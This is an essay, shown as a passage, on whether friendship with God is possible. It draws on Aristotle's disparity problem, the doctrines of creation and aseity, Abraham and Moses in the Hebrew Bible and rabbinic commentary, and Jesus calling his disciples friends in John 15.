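# Friendship with God in Christian, Jewish and Islamic Theology

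## Why friendship with God looks impossible

Jewish, Christian and Islamic writers have given the name "friend of God" to prophets, disciples, mystics and others whom they believed to be unusually close to him. All three religions give Abraham this title. God calls him a friend in the Hebrew Bible (Isaiah 41:8), the New Testament Letter of James repeats the title (James 2:23), and in the Quran God takes him as an intimate friend (4:125).

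Jews, Christians and Muslims also teach that God has no equal, that he made everything else and needs none of it, and that he surpasses human beings in every respect. But friendship seems to need at least some equality. This is the disparity problem. Isaiah calls Abraham God's friend, yet *Friends of God* observes that people rarely describe God's dealings with humans as friendship, and the disparity problem may be one reason why.

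Aristotle, who belonged to none of the three religions, put the difficulty most sharply. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (fourth century BC), he devoted two of the ten books to friendship and concluded that a human being and a god are too far apart to be friends. Later theologians had to respond to him, and in the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas based his defence of friendship with God largely on Aristotle's own ideas.

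### What Aristotle asks of friends

Aristotle distinguishes friendship from the love of things. A person can love wine, but it would be ridiculous to wish the wine well; at most, one hopes it will keep so that one can drink it later. Friends wish each other good for the other's sake. Aristotle adds that both must know of this goodwill, so two people who admire each other from a distance, each unaware of what the other feels, are not yet friends.

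Aristotle then sorts friendships by what the friends love in each other: usefulness, pleasant company or good character. Friends of the first two kinds drift apart once the advantage or the fun runs out. The fullest friendship joins good people who are alike in virtue and love each other for what they are. It is rare and takes time, and Aristotle cites a proverb that people cannot know each other until they have eaten salt together.

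Friends also need to share a life, and Aristotle says nothing is more characteristic of them than living together. By this he means sharing conversation and thought, not just feeding in the same field as cattle do. He adds that distance interrupts what friends do together without immediately ending the friendship, but that a long absence seems to make them forget it.

Aristotle allows friendship between unequals, such as parent and child, older and younger people, or ruler and subject. Such friends restore the balance by loving in proportion, so the better or more useful friend should receive more love than he gives. They can also exchange different things, with the superior getting more honour and the inferior more help. When a debt is too large to repay, as with parents and the gods, Aristotle thinks friendship requires only that the debtor give what he can. So far, it seems that a god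 could have human friends, provided they loved him enough.

### The distance at which friendship ends

In the seventh chapter of Book VIII, Aristotle argues that justice puts merit first and equal amounts second, while friendship reverses the order. Proportionate love can therefore make up for a moderate gap between friends, but not for an enormous one. When two people stand very far apart in virtue, wealth or anything else, they stop being friends and do not even expect to be, just as ordinary people do not expect to be friends with kings. The gods are the clearest case, since they surpass human beings in every good thing. Aristotle admits that he cannot say exactly where the line runs. He holds that a friendship can survive the loss of a great deal, but that no friendship is possible with someone as distant as a god.

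A puzzle follows. Friends wish each other the greatest goods, and to be a god would surely be among the greatest. But a friend who became a god would move out of reach, and both would lose a friend, which is itself a good thing to have. So do friends really wish each other the best? Aristotle answers that to wish someone good for his own sake is to wish it for him as the sort of being he is. One wishes a human friend the greatest goods that he can have while remaining human. (He adds, a little drily, that perhaps one does not wish him quite all of those, since everyone wishes good to himself most of all.)

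The puzzle bears on the one obvious way around the disparity problem, which is to raise the human being to God's level. Flannery, in *Can an Aristotelian Consider Himself a Friend of God?*, reports that Aspasius, a commentator of the second century AD, thought this change impossible and took Aristotle to be discussing a mere hypothesis. Flannery concludes that, on Aristotle's terms, a man could become God's friend only by ceasing to be a man. Anyone who proposes this solution therefore has to explain how a person can rise to God's level and remain human.

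Aristotle is less consistent on the subject than Book VIII, chapter 7, suggests. In chapter 12 he compares the friendship of human beings towards gods to that of children towards parents, because in both cases the superior party has given the inferior existence, nourishment and education. Flannery explains this through a distinction Aristotle draws in the *Eudemian Ethics* between friendship and being friends. The Greek word *philia*, translated as "friendship", covers many kinds of attachment, including the care of a good king for his subjects or a shepherd for his sheep, though no one would call the shepherd and his sheep friends. In this sense, God can be a benefactor and human beings can be grateful to him without either being the other's friend.

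That reading seems right, and it matters for everything that comes later, because an author who writes of friendship with God may mean only that God is generous and that people should be thankful. Aristotle did not object to that. He denied that God and human beings can be friends in the full sense, and he had more than one reason. Flannery quotes the *Eudemian Ethics* for the argument that God needs nothing and so does not need a friend. He also cites the *Magna Moralia*, which he takes for a student's record of Aristotle's teaching, for the objection that friendship requires affection in return and God does not return it. These arguments are separate, so someone who closed the distance between God and a human being would still have to explain why God would want a friend.

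Other Greeks used the word "friend" more freely. Dudziková (2020), in *Friendship with God as an Ultimate Ideal*, points out that in the centuries after Aristotle it was also the term for a king's adviser, who could never match the king in power or wealth but had the right to speak frankly to him. The Stoic philosophers called the sage a friend of the gods, though they thought such a person about as rare as the phoenix. The classicist David Konstan, whose work Dudziková discusses, finds most of the Greek examples unconvincing, because the Greek word for "friend" is also an adjective meaning "dear", and many supposed friends of the gods are only described as dear to them. Konstan also holds that Christians took their idea of friendship with God from the Bible, with little or no Greek influence, and never meant it to imply equality. Dudziková doubts this last point, citing ancient Jewish and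 Christian authors who had read Greek philosophy.

If Konstan is right, it would be unfair to fault a biblical writer for breaking Aristotle's rules, but the difficulty would remain, because modern philosophers arrive at similar rules without considering Greek gods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship*, nearly all of them require that friends care about each other for the other's sake, and most accounts add intimacy and shared activity. Most also treat friendship as a relationship between equals, although a minority allow for friendship between parents and their children. Friendship, unlike love, must also be mutual.

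### What the three religions add

Aristotle's gods are far above human beings, but the difference is one of degree. They have more of the same good things that people have, much as a king has more money than a farmer. Jewish, Christian and Muslim theologians came to believe that God differs from people in kind.

The difficulty begins with creation from nothing, the doctrine that God used no existing material when he made the world. McFarland, in *Creation*, contrasts God with a carpenter making a table. The qualities of the wood limit what the carpenter can do, and the finished table goes on standing after he leaves the room. According to the doctrine, nothing limited God when he made the world, and only his will keeps it in being now. If he stopped willing it for a moment, it would cease to exist. McFarland writes as a Christian but notes that Jews and Muslims taught the same.

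The doctrine of creation from nothing may well be younger than Abraham's title of God's friend. McFarland notes that the Hebrew of the first verses of Genesis can mean either that God made everything or that he shaped a formless waste that was already there. *Creatio ex nihilo in Palestinian Judaism and Early Christianity* (2012) describes a near-consensus among scholars that scripture does not affirm creation from nothing and that Christians first developed the idea in the second century, then re-examines that view in light of early Jewish readings. If that view is right, whoever first called Abraham God's friend did not yet face the problem in its hardest form, whereas later readers inherited both the title and the doctrine.

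Transcendence follows from creation. It means that God is of a wholly different order from anything created, so even "far above" is misleading. McFarland says that the highest angel and a wisp of interstellar dust resemble each other more than either resembles God. This undermines Aristotle's remedy for unequal friendships, which is proportionate affection. Proportion works between a rich friend and a poor one because both can be measured in money, but it is hard to see what it could mean between two beings with no common measure.

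Not every theologian concludes that God is too distant for friendship. In *God is Not Your Buddy*, Remenyi denies that God is one person among other persons or one thing among other things, but argues that this difference allows God to be closer to people. Two creatures can get in each other's way, whereas a God who is the ground of everything competes with nothing, and so he can be closer to people than they are to themselves without crowding them out. This is a good answer to the problem of distance. It is less helpful on mutuality, because it is harder to imagine exchanging goodwill with the ground of all reality than with a very great king.

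The third addition is aseity, from the Latin *a se*, "from himself". *Divine aseity and the paradox of divine self-limitation* (Antombikums, 2025) defines it as God's being the source and reason of his own existence. Most believers take this to mean that God depends on nothing else, not that he caused himself. The medieval Jewish philosopher Moses Maimonides writes in his *Foundations of the Torah* that nothing else could exist if God did not, but that God would remain just as he is if nothing else existed.

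According to the doctrine of aseity, God needs nothing and so cannot be using anyone. McFarland infers that creation was a gift from which God gained nothing. Such a gift shows the disinterested goodwill that Aristotle required of the best friends. But if God needs nothing, humans have nothing obvious to offer God.

### Four tests

Aristotle's conditions for friendship conflict with these doctrines on four points: equality, reciprocity, shared life and free agreement. The following sections ask how each case addresses all four, since a theologian may try to meet a condition or may argue that friendship never required it.

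Equality comes first because Aristotle's argument depends on it. A primary-school teacher and her pupils may be very fond of each other, but she does not confide in a seven-year-old when her marriage is in trouble. They lack a common footing, which affection alone does not supply. Any claim that God and a human being have such a footing raises the question of its source. The person might have it by nature, or God might confer it. Aristotle hints at another source when he remarks that loving, more than anything else, can make unequals equal, though he did not think it could make humans equal to the gods.

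The test of return is hard to meet with God because he lacks nothing that a person could give him. According to The Gospel Coalition's *The Eternality and Aseity of God*, people give God only what he first gave them, and he owes them nothing for it. They are like a girl who buys her mother a scarf with pocket money from her mother, except that the mother gains a scarf and God gains nothing. Even goodwill towards God is difficult, because wishing someone well usually means wishing him something he lacks. *A Thomistic Model of Friendship with God as Deification* (2018) raises this as an objection that any account of mutual goodwill with God must meet.

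Aristotle's reasons for thinking that a happy and self-sufficient person will still want friends do not apply to God. He argues in Book IX that people are social by nature, find it hard to keep up any activity alone, and see a friend's good actions more clearly than their own. These reasons all depend on human limits, which God does not have.

Two school friends who move to different continents and stop writing may still wish each other well, but they no longer share a life. *A Thomistic Model of Friendship with God as Deification* states the objection that God's transcendence seems to rule out living anywhere near him. Yet a creator who keeps every creature in existence is never absent from any of them. Presence alone is not enough for friendship, however, since Aristotle distinguishes sharing a life from merely feeding in the same place, as cattle do. The question is whether God and the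 person share anything like conversation and thought, and whether the person can contribute to it.

Friendship requires free agreement, which command puts at risk. If a manager orders his staff to attend his birthday dinner, their attendance doesn't show which of them are his friends. Aristotle says that mutual love involves choice and that nobody should make a man his friend against his will. His harshest example is slavery, which he accepted. He writes that a master cannot be friends with a slave as a slave, because a slave in that role is a living tool. But the master can be friends with the same person as a human being, because there is some justice between any people who can share in a law or be party to an agreement.

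Believers in all three religions call themselves God's servants and speak of his commands, so it is unclear whether they see the relationship as friendship or as service. They also speak of covenants, which are binding agreements with promises and duties on each side. God takes on his duties freely, as The Gospel Coalition stresses, since nobody could impose them on him. It is harder to judge how freely people agree, because they depend on God's will for their existence even as they answer him, and they have to consider what might happen if they refuse.

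## Abraham and Moses in the Hebrew Bible and its early readers

The Hebrew Bible calls Abraham God's friend only twice. In Isaiah 41:8, God addresses Israel as his servant and as the offspring of "Abraham my friend". In 2 Chronicles 20:7, King Jehoshaphat, facing an invasion, reminds God that he gave the land to the descendants of "Abraham your friend". Exodus 33:11 says that God spoke with Moses as a man speaks to his friend.

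Gruber, in *Were Abraham and God "Friends"?*, quotes C. S. Lewis's remark in *The Four Loves* that friendship is "very rarely the image" in Scripture for love between God and human beings. A father's affection and a lover's passion are far more common. Lewis guessed that these images are safer because only a lunatic would take them literally, whereas people might come to think of God as a friend like any other.

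The title also seems to be late. Hermann Spieckermann and David Carr's *Abraham* (2009), in the Encyclopedia of the Bible and Its Reception, dates every mention of Abraham in the prophetic books to the Babylonian exile of the sixth century BC or later. It also counts Abraham's argument with God over Sodom among the parts of his story that were written later.

### "One who loves" and "fellow"

The Hebrew word in both verses about Abraham is *ohev*, an active participle meaning "one who loves". On the plainest reading, God in Isaiah is speaking of "Abraham, who loves me", which leaves open whether God loves Abraham. In the Septuagint, the Greek translation that Jews made in the last centuries BC, God is the one who loves. intertextual.bible's *Texts in Conversation*, which sets biblical verses beside later texts, gives Greek wording that means "whom I loved" in Isaiah and "your beloved" in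 Chronicles. Friendship requires love in both directions, but each version of the verses expresses only one.

The Letter of James, written in Greek in the first century AD, uses a third word, calling Abraham God's *philos*, the ordinary Greek word for a friend (2:23). Gruber concludes that "friend" misrepresents the Hebrew, since loving someone is not the same as being friends with him. That goes a little too far, because Proverbs 18:24 contrasts a man's many companions with an *ohev* who sticks closer than a brother, where the word can hardly mean anything but a friend. Most of the English versions compared on Bible Gateway have "my friend" in Isaiah, though Young's Literal Translation has "My lover". "Friend" is a fair translation, but the word alone does not show that God returned Abraham's love.

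The case for "friend" in Exodus 33:11 is weaker. The Hebrew word there is *re'a*, which means a fellow or companion and is translated "neighbour" in "love your neighbour as yourself" (Leviticus 19:18). It is part of an idiom, "a man to his *re'a*", which elsewhere usually means "to one another", as when the sailors in Jonah tell one another to cast lots. In *Friends with God?*, Lapsley (2004) counts fifteen uses of the idiom in the Hebrew Bible and finds that the New Revised Standard Version uses "friend" only in this verse. The Jewish Publication Society's translation keeps the usual sense here, with "as one man speaks to another".

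Lapsley, a scholar of the Hebrew Bible, still defends "friend" because the verse also says that God spoke to Moses "face to face". The biblical writers use that expression only for meetings between God and human beings, and such meetings are frightening. Jacob is amazed to have survived his, and God has to assure Gideon that he will not die. In Exodus 33 the same kind of meeting becomes as ordinary as a conversation between two people. Lapsley adds that the idiom translated with "friend" elsewhere refers to equals, which makes it startling when God is the speaker. In that respect "as one man speaks to another" is the more daring translation, since it implies equality, while a man's friend can be far above him.

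The closeness has a limit, because later in the chapter God tells Moses that nobody can see his face and live. Wessner (2002), in *Toward a Literary Understanding of Moses and the Lord "Face to Face"*, seems right to see no contradiction with the earlier passage, which is about speech rather than sight. Wessner also argues from the form of the Hebrew verb that God is always the active party and Moses the passive one. This is less convincing, because the form is the usual one for speaking, and Abraham uses it of himself when he ventures to speak to God about Sodom.

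### The argument over Sodom

Genesis 18 gives a fuller picture of Abraham's relationship with God than either of the verses that call him God's friend, though its Hebrew text does not use the word. Three visitors have eaten with Abraham and promised him a son. As they set off towards Sodom, God asks whether to hide from Abraham what he is about to do. He decides not to, because Abraham will become a great nation and because God has "known" him, so that Abraham will teach his household to do what is right and just. (One translation on Knowing Jesus' *Genesis 18:16-33* renders "known him" as "become his intimate friend", which is the translator's interpretation.) God then says that the outcry against Sodom and Gomorrah is great and that he will go down to see whether it is true.

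God has not yet said that he will destroy anything, but Abraham concludes that he will and asks whether God will sweep away the righteous with the wicked. He asks God to spare the whole city of Sodom if fifty righteous people live there, rather than just let those fifty leave first. Killing the innocent with the guilty, he says, would be unworthy of God: "Shall not the Judge of all the earth do justly?" God agrees to spare Sodom if he finds fifty.

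Abraham admits that he is only dust and ashes, but asks whether God would destroy the whole city if the fifty righteous people were five short. The wording is clever, since five sounds like a much smaller matter than forty-five. God agrees to forty-five, and then to forty, thirty and twenty. Abraham twice begs him not to be angry, promises to speak only once more, and gets him down to ten. God accepts every figure without bargaining. God then leaves, Abraham goes home, and in the next chapter God destroys the city.

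Spieckermann and Carr call Abraham's intercession for Sodom unsuccessful. It did not save the city, but according to Genesis 19:29 God remembered Abraham and brought his nephew Lot out alive.

In Sefaria's *Challenging God*, Jonathan Sacks, a former chief rabbi in Britain, reads God's question about whether to hide his plan from Abraham as an invitation to speak. God also supplies the words for Abraham's protest, since he mentions what is "right" and "just" before Abraham uses the same Hebrew roots. Abraham cannot know more than God or be more just, so Sacks explains the invitation by arguing that a fair trial needs someone to speak for the accused, even when the judge is never wrong. God wants Abraham to be counsel for the defence, on this reading. Sacks compares this to a rule in Jewish law that a court must dismiss a capital case if all the judges vote to convict, because nobody has argued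 the other side.

Enter the Bible's *God Consults with Abraham* treats God's decision about Sodom as preliminary, so Abraham's questions could still affect it. God's plan to go and look for himself supports this reading. Sacks thinks the verdict was never in doubt, because Genesis has already described the men of Sodom as very wicked (13:13), and when the visitors reach the city, every man there joins the mob outside Lot's house.

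Either reading can explain the argument, but neither quite makes it a sign of friendship, since two people can argue for years without becoming friends. God's decision to confide in Abraham looks more like friendship than the argument that follows does. The rabbis noticed this. Sefaria's *Sodom and Gomorrah* quotes a passage of Genesis Rabbah, an early rabbinic commentary, in which God asks whether he should destroy the children "without informing the father who loves me".

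Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Lekh Lekha*, a talk from an Israeli religious academy, makes the same point by comparing Abraham to the son of an army chief of staff and Moses to one of the generals. The chief of staff may tell both about his plans, the general because he has work to do and the son because his father is fond of him.

The comparison does not fully fit Genesis 18, where God confides in Abraham partly because Abraham is to teach his descendants justice. A closer parallel may be the "friend" of a Greek king, who had the right to speak frankly to him. Abraham does not pretend to be God's equal, and he apologises more as his requests grow bolder. But he holds God to a standard they both accept, and God does not rebuke him.

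### Moses goes further

Moses argues with God more often than Abraham does, and with more success. At the burning bush he objects repeatedly to the mission God has given him, and finally begs God to send someone else. When his first appeal to Pharaoh makes the Israelites' lives worse, he asks why God has mistreated them and why God ever sent him.

Moses's boldest protest comes after the Israelites have made a golden calf to worship. God tells Moses to leave him alone so that he can destroy them. Moses refuses, asks what the Egyptians will think, and reminds God of his promises to Abraham, Isaac and Jacob. In the translation Lapsley uses, "The LORD changed his mind". Sacks's account of Sodom does not fit this case so well, because here the argument does change God's decision. Moses later asks God to forgive the people or else blot him out of God's book.

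Lapsley finds four features of friendship in these stories: regular meetings, give and take, self-assertion and the frank expression of emotion. The meetings take place at a tent that Moses pitches outside the camp, and the Hebrew verbs indicate that he did this habitually. Jacob and Gideon each met God face to face once, but Moses did so regularly. Lapsley thinks this habit explains why Moses could be so demanding in the verses that follow. The other Israelites kept God at a distance and offered him little besides obedience, which they soon gave up.

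Lapsley answers the objection that God and Moses are unequal by pointing out that many lasting friendships join unequal people, such as the old and the young or the powerful and the powerless. Aristotle would have accepted these examples, but friendships between humans cannot show that the much wider gap between a man and a god does not matter.

### A promise that binds the stronger party

When Moses reminds God of his promises, he is appealing to a covenant, the idea in the Hebrew Bible that comes closest to answering the disparity problem. A covenant does not change the weaker party's position, but the stronger party limits what he himself may do.

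In Genesis 15, Abraham asks how he can be sure of getting the land God has promised him. God tells him to bring several animals, and Abraham cuts the larger ones in half and lays the halves opposite each other. After dark, while Abraham is in a deep sleep, a smoking fire pot and a flaming torch pass between the pieces. Spieckermann and Carr explain the scene by comparing it to ancient Near Eastern treaty ceremonies, in which a party swore by cursing itself. Whoever walked between the pieces accepted that he would share the animals' fate if he broke his word. In this scene only the fire, which stands for God, passes between them, so Abraham swears nothing.

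Some covenants in the Bible are less one-sided. Lapsley writes that for the last half-century scholars have compared Israel's covenant with treaties between an overlord and a vassal, in which the vassal owes obedience. A fellow scholar told her that friendship and covenant seemed "completely antithetical". That view has some merit, since a binding agreement doesn't require friendship. A mortgage, for example, binds the bank so that the borrower can sue if the bank breaks the terms, but it doesn't make them friends.

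A covenant gives Abraham and Moses the right to complain. God is not a fellow human being, but his agreement with Abraham creates the kind of justice between them that Aristotle found even between master and slave. Affection must have a source other than the agreement. In Deuteronomy 7:7–8, Moses gives the Israelites two reasons why God chose them, first that he loved them and then that he was keeping his oath to their ancestors. Lapsley reads the love as primary.

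Covenant also helps explain how Isaiah 41:8 can set "servant" beside "friend". Israel is the servant in that verse and Abraham is the friend, but God also calls Abraham "my servant" in Genesis 26:24, and The Jewish Star's *How is it that Avraham is both 'ohavi' and 'avdi'?* notes that Abraham is the only patriarch to have both titles. The combination was less odd in Hebrew than in English, because a king's ministers were also his "servants", and the word could be an honour. In Isaiah both titles reassure a defeated people, and in the next verse God tells them that he has chosen them and not rejected them. The two words became alternatives only later, most famously when Jesus tells his disciples in John 15 that he no longer calls them servants.

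### How Abraham earned the title

Genesis 18 might seem the obvious chapter to explain why Abraham was God's friend. Several early readers looked instead to his obedience.

The Book of Jubilees, a Jewish retelling of Genesis and part of Exodus from the second century BC, leaves out Abraham's argument with God over Sodom. In it, Abraham undergoes ten tests. Hanneken, in *Ten-Times-Tested Abraham in the Book of Jubilees*, identifies Jubilees as the earliest source for the number and suggests that "ten times" simply meant "thoroughly", since the tests in the book are hard to count. In the story of the sacrifice of Isaac, a hostile spirit called Mastema urges God to find out whether Abraham loves his son too much to obey.

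In *The Book of Jubilees*, Abraham's tenth test comes when Sarah dies and he needs somewhere to bury her. God has promised him the whole country, yet he has to ask the Hittites for a cave and pay them 400 pieces of silver for it. He never mentions the promise or complains, and for this the heavenly tablets list him as "a friend of the Lord". He becomes a friend here by keeping quiet when he has good reason to speak, whereas in Genesis he speaks up when he thinks God may be about to do wrong.

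Jubilees, unlike the Hebrew text of Isaiah, describes the love between God and Abraham as mutual. In chapter 17, voices in heaven report that the Lord loved Abraham, and three verses later the narrator calls Abraham "one who loved the Lord".

The Damascus Document is the work of a strict Jewish group whose writings were also found among the Dead Sea Scrolls. In Solomon Schechter's 1910 version, which *Damascus Document Translations* reproduces, Abraham became a friend of God because he kept God's commandments and did not choose "the will of his own spirit". He passed this way of life on to Isaac and Jacob, who were recorded as "friends of God and men of the covenant for ever". The phrase is no easier to translate here than in Isaiah, and Lizorkin-Eyzenberg's *Sabbath Keeping in Qumran* has "lovers of God". The title is now open to descendants who obey as Abraham did, and it is hard to distinguish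 from membership of the covenant.

James also connects the title with Isaac. To argue that faith without works is dead, he cites Abraham, who believed God and then proved it by offering his son on the altar. James quotes Genesis 15:6, where God counts Abraham's belief as righteousness, and adds that people called Abraham God's friend. In another early work, the Testament of Abraham, friendship with God does not spare Abraham from death, but it does bring him advance notice. In the passage quoted on intertextual.bible, God sends the archangel Michael to tell "my beloved friend" that he is about to die, so that he can put his affairs in order.

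Philo of Alexandria, a Jewish philosopher who wrote in Greek in the first century AD, quotes Genesis 18 in *De Sobrietate*. In his version, God says that he will not hide his plans from Abraham "who is dear to me", in Charles Yonge's 1854 translation. The Greek word is *philos*, so "my friend" is equally possible. The Hebrew verse has only Abraham's name at this point, and the usual text of the Septuagint adds "my servant" where Philo has *philos*.

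The change suits Philo's argument. He holds that God is lord and master of the world of the senses, but saviour and benefactor of the higher good that only the mind can grasp, because what is wise is dearer to him than what is slavish. Philo describes the person who has this inheritance as God's adopted son, the only true king and the only free man. This person sounds much like the Stoic sage and must be nearly as rare. Philo treats friendship as a step above service, whereas in the Damascus Document it is a reward for good service.

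### Love and fear among the rabbis

The rabbis of the following centuries usually took *ohev* in its active sense and made Abraham the model of a person who loves God. In Sifre Deuteronomy 32, which intertextual.bible dates to about AD 200, Rabbi Meir explains the command to love God with all one's heart by pointing to Abraham, whom God calls "My lover". In the Babylonian Talmud (Sotah 31a), the same rabbi cites Isaiah 41:8 to show that when Genesis describes Abraham as God-fearing, it means fear that came from love. Another rabbi adds that the merit of acting from fear lasts a thousand generations, and the merit of acting from love lasts two thousand.

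The eleventh-century French commentator Rashi explained that this love was special because Abraham came to God unprompted, as someone might choose a friend. In his comment on Isaiah 41:8, quoted in The Jewish Star, God says that Abraham came to know him "purely out of love", without rebuke and without having learned to do so from his forebears.

The Mekhilta, an early rabbinic commentary on Exodus, extends the title to converts. It ranks someone whom the king loves above someone who loves the king, then lists honours to show that converts share every title that Israel has. Israelites are God's "lovers" because Isaiah speaks of the offspring of Abraham, "My lover". For converts, the Mekhilta cites Deuteronomy 10:18, where God loves the stranger. Because God does the loving in that verse, converts rank higher by the Mekhilta's own standard. The scholar Ruth Sheridan, quoted by intertextual.bible,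 points out that the rabbis apply Isaiah's word to Abraham's descendants as a group and then to people who do not descend from him.

Avot de-Rabbi Natan, another rabbinic collection, lists the people whom Scripture calls God's servants and those it calls God's friends. Abraham is on both lists, but Moses is only among the servants. The Har Etzion talk builds on this by having Abraham represent love and Moses fear. This contrast is too neat, because it relies on Numbers 12:7, where God calls Moses "my servant", and overlooks the next verse, where God says he speaks with Moses "mouth to mouth", a closeness he grants to no other prophet.

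The talk is more persuasive on the danger that a person who loves God without fear may come to see himself as God's equal. It argues that this danger is why Abraham, the great lover of God, had to face the command to sacrifice Isaac. Lewis had the same worry about the word "friend".

Rashi was willing to call God a friend. In the Talmud (Shabbat 31a), a man asks the sage Hillel to teach him the whole Torah while he stands on one foot, and Hillel tells him not to do to his fellow what he would hate himself. Rashi's first explanation is that the "fellow" is God, and he cites Proverbs 27:10, "Do not forsake your friend or your father's friend." He reasons that since you would hate a friend to ignore what you said, you should not ignore what God says. Rashi also gives the ordinary explanation, that the fellow is another person. The first reading is bold because it asks people to imagine God's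 side of the friendship by consulting their own feelings, though Rashi still concludes that they should obey.

### The four tests

None of these writers claims that Abraham or Moses is God's equal. Abraham calls himself dust and ashes in the middle of his boldest speech. But he and God share an idea of justice, which gives them some common ground because it lets Abraham say that an act would be wrong even for God. Aristotle would not have thought this enough for friendship, since two parties can agree about justice without being equally just.

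As the Hebrew word *ohev* indicates, Abraham gives God love in return. He also gives loyalty, and he teaches his household. Sacks goes further and says that God "needs humanity to become His partner in the administration of justice". That conflicts with aseity if it means that God lacks something. It could mean only that God, though he needs no help, has chosen to judge in a way that leaves room for a human advocate. But then Abraham's contribution matters because God has decided that it should. Genesis and Exodus do not raise this difficulty. They describe a God who gets angry, listens and changes his mind, and it is easy to see how a person could give something to such a God. Later theologians, who denied that God could change or lack anything, had to find another explanation of what a person could give him.

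Moses comes closest to sharing a life with God. They meet regularly, talk about what matters to them both, and quarrel. This is the conversation and thought that Aristotle had in mind, and Moses contributes at least half of it. Abraham's meetings with God are years apart, and God leaves at the end of the longest one. Even Moses's life with God is only partly shared, since he returns to his own tent and never sees God's face.

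The evidence that these friendships were freely agreed is mixed. God binds himself in Genesis 15 without asking Abraham to swear anything, and both men can object to God's plans without losing his favour. But Moses did not choose his role. When he asked God to send someone else, God grew angry, and a few verses later God met Moses on the road and tried to kill him. Lapsley suggests that Moses's reluctance may have provoked the attack, and adds that the two were not yet friends. Abraham pleaded six times for the people of Sodom, but when God told him to sacrifice his own son in Genesis 22, he set out early the next morning with no recorded objection.

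## Servants and friends in the Gospel of John

Jesus calls his disciples friends in the Gospel of John, which dates from about the end of the first century AD. At supper on the night before his death, he tells them that he no longer calls them servants (15:15). "Servants" is a mild translation of the Greek *doulos*, which ordinarily means a slave, and some English versions on Bible Hub's *John 15:15* have "slaves".

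John opens his Gospel by identifying Jesus with the Word who was God and became flesh (1:1, 14). In his view, then, the disciples had a friend who was both God and a man.

### What Jesus does for his friends

The passage about friendship (15:12–17) begins and ends with a command to love one another. In between, Jesus mentions dying for his friends, telling them what he knows and choosing them.

Jesus says that nobody has greater love than a person who lays down his life for his friends. Greek and Roman readers knew this ideal well. In *Jesus as Friend in the Gospel of John*, O'Day quotes Aristotle's remark that a virtuous man will die for his friends if he must, and finds the same thought in Plato. She thinks Jesus stands apart because he "did what the philosophers only talked about". Earlier in the Gospel he calls himself the good shepherd who lays down his life for the sheep, and insists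 that nobody takes his life from him (10:11–18). When soldiers come to arrest him, he steps forward to meet them and asks them to let his disciples go (18:4–8).

A common objection is that dying for one's enemies would show even greater love, and Paul says in Romans 5 that Christ did this. In *‘I Call You Friends’*, Eng agrees with earlier commentators that Jesus is not comparing friends with enemies here. Plough's *I Have Called You Friends* (2026) reconciles the two passages by arguing that Jesus died to make friends of his enemies.

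Jesus stops calling the disciples slaves because a slave does not know what his master is doing, whereas he has told them everything he heard from his Father. God similarly confided a single plan to Abraham, the one concerning Sodom. The word "everything" is puzzling because Jesus says in the next chapter that he has many more things to tell the disciples, which they cannot bear yet (16:12). An older commentary on OpenBible's *John 15:15* explains that he held back only what they could not yet understand. Culy (2010), in *Echoes of Friendship in the Gospel of John*, takes "everything" to describe how open Jesus is with them rather than how much he has told them.

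Finally, Jesus tells the disciples that they did not choose him but that he chose them. Rashi would later praise Abraham, by contrast, for coming to God unprompted. Friendship requires both sides to agree freely. Jesus makes the first approach, as someone must in any friendship, but the disciples are free to leave. When many followers desert him in chapter 6, he asks the remaining twelve whether they want to go too. Judas later leaves during the supper, after Jesus has washed his feet.

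### "If you do what I command you"

Right after speaking of dying for one's friends, Jesus says, "You are my friends if you do what I command you" (15:14). From anyone else, this condition would sound more like an employer's than a friend's. Culy expects most modern readers to agree with Philodemus, an Epicurean philosopher of the first century BC, who said of friendship between gods and mortals that "we do not seem to call such things friendship".

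Some commentators deny that Jesus is setting a condition. D. A. Carson, for instance, writes that obedience does not make people Jesus' friends but characterises those who already are. Eng objects that the same Greek construction, *ean* ("if") with a verb in the present tense, introduces real conditions elsewhere in John. It does, but the grammar doesn't settle the matter, because an "if" can also introduce a sign. A patient has a fever if the thermometer reads 39 degrees, but the thermometer doesn't cause the fever. John uses the same construction for a sign in 13:35, where Jesus says that everyone will know who his disciples are if they love one another.

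In John 15:14, Jesus tells the disciples that they are his friends if they do what he commands. O'Day (2008), in *I Have Called You Friends*, points out that this condition seems to disappear in the next verse, where Jesus calls them friends before they have had time to obey. Later that night Peter, who has just offered to die for Jesus, denies three times that he is his disciple. Peter would have lost the friendship within hours if it had depended on perfect obedience, but after the resurrection Jesus asks him three times whether he loves him and puts him in charge of his followers (21:15–17).

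Jesus commands his friends to love one another, and Susan Elliott, a scholar on whom both Culy and Eng draw, argues that slaves could not have obeyed. The only relationship the law recognised for a slave was the one with his master, and his life was not his own to lay down. A slave's act of service also would not show what he felt, since he might have had no choice. Her argument fits slaves' legal position better than their actual lives, because slaves certainly loved their families and friends. But it does explain why Jesus stops calling the disciples slaves while giving them an order, since the love he asks for only counts if they give it freely.

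### Friends of Caesar

Eng explains the condition by arguing that "friend" here means a client. Roman patronage was a lasting exchange of favours between people of unequal rank. The patron supplied goods, influence or protection, and the client gave loyalty and public praise in return. The word *cliens* had become rather humiliating, so patrons usually called their clients friends. Eng compares the opening of *The Godfather*, where Don Corleone grants an undertaker a favour in the name of friendship and says he may one day ask for one back.

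Several details fit a reading of the disciples as clients and Jesus as their patron. Freed slaves became the clients of their former masters, much as the disciples go from being slaves to being friends. A patron could also obtain favours for his clients from someone more powerful, and Jesus promises that the Father will grant what the disciples ask in his name. Even the emperor had friends of this kind. Local rulers put the title *philokaisar*, "friend of Caesar", on their coins, and seven different coins with it circulated under Caligula. In John 19:12, the Roman governor Pilate wants to release Jesus, and the accusers warn him that he is no friend of Caesar if he does. Eng concludes that the disciples are like client kings, who act for their patron while he is away and remain his subordinates.

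Patronage explains how a superior could call people friends and still give them orders, but it explains less well why he would die for them. Eng concedes that no patron would do this for a client, and infers that Jesus was claiming to be a greater patron than Caesar. That makes the theory hard to test, because Eng counts both the resemblances to patronage and the most important difference as evidence for it.

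Culy adds that John uses "friend" for a political ally only in 19:12, and for personal friends everywhere else. In 11:11, for example, Jesus speaks to the disciples of "our friend Lazarus", who was not their client. The title "friend of Caesar" is more useful as a contrast, since Pilate keeps Caesar's friendship by handing over Jesus, who is about to die for his own friends.

### Speaking plainly

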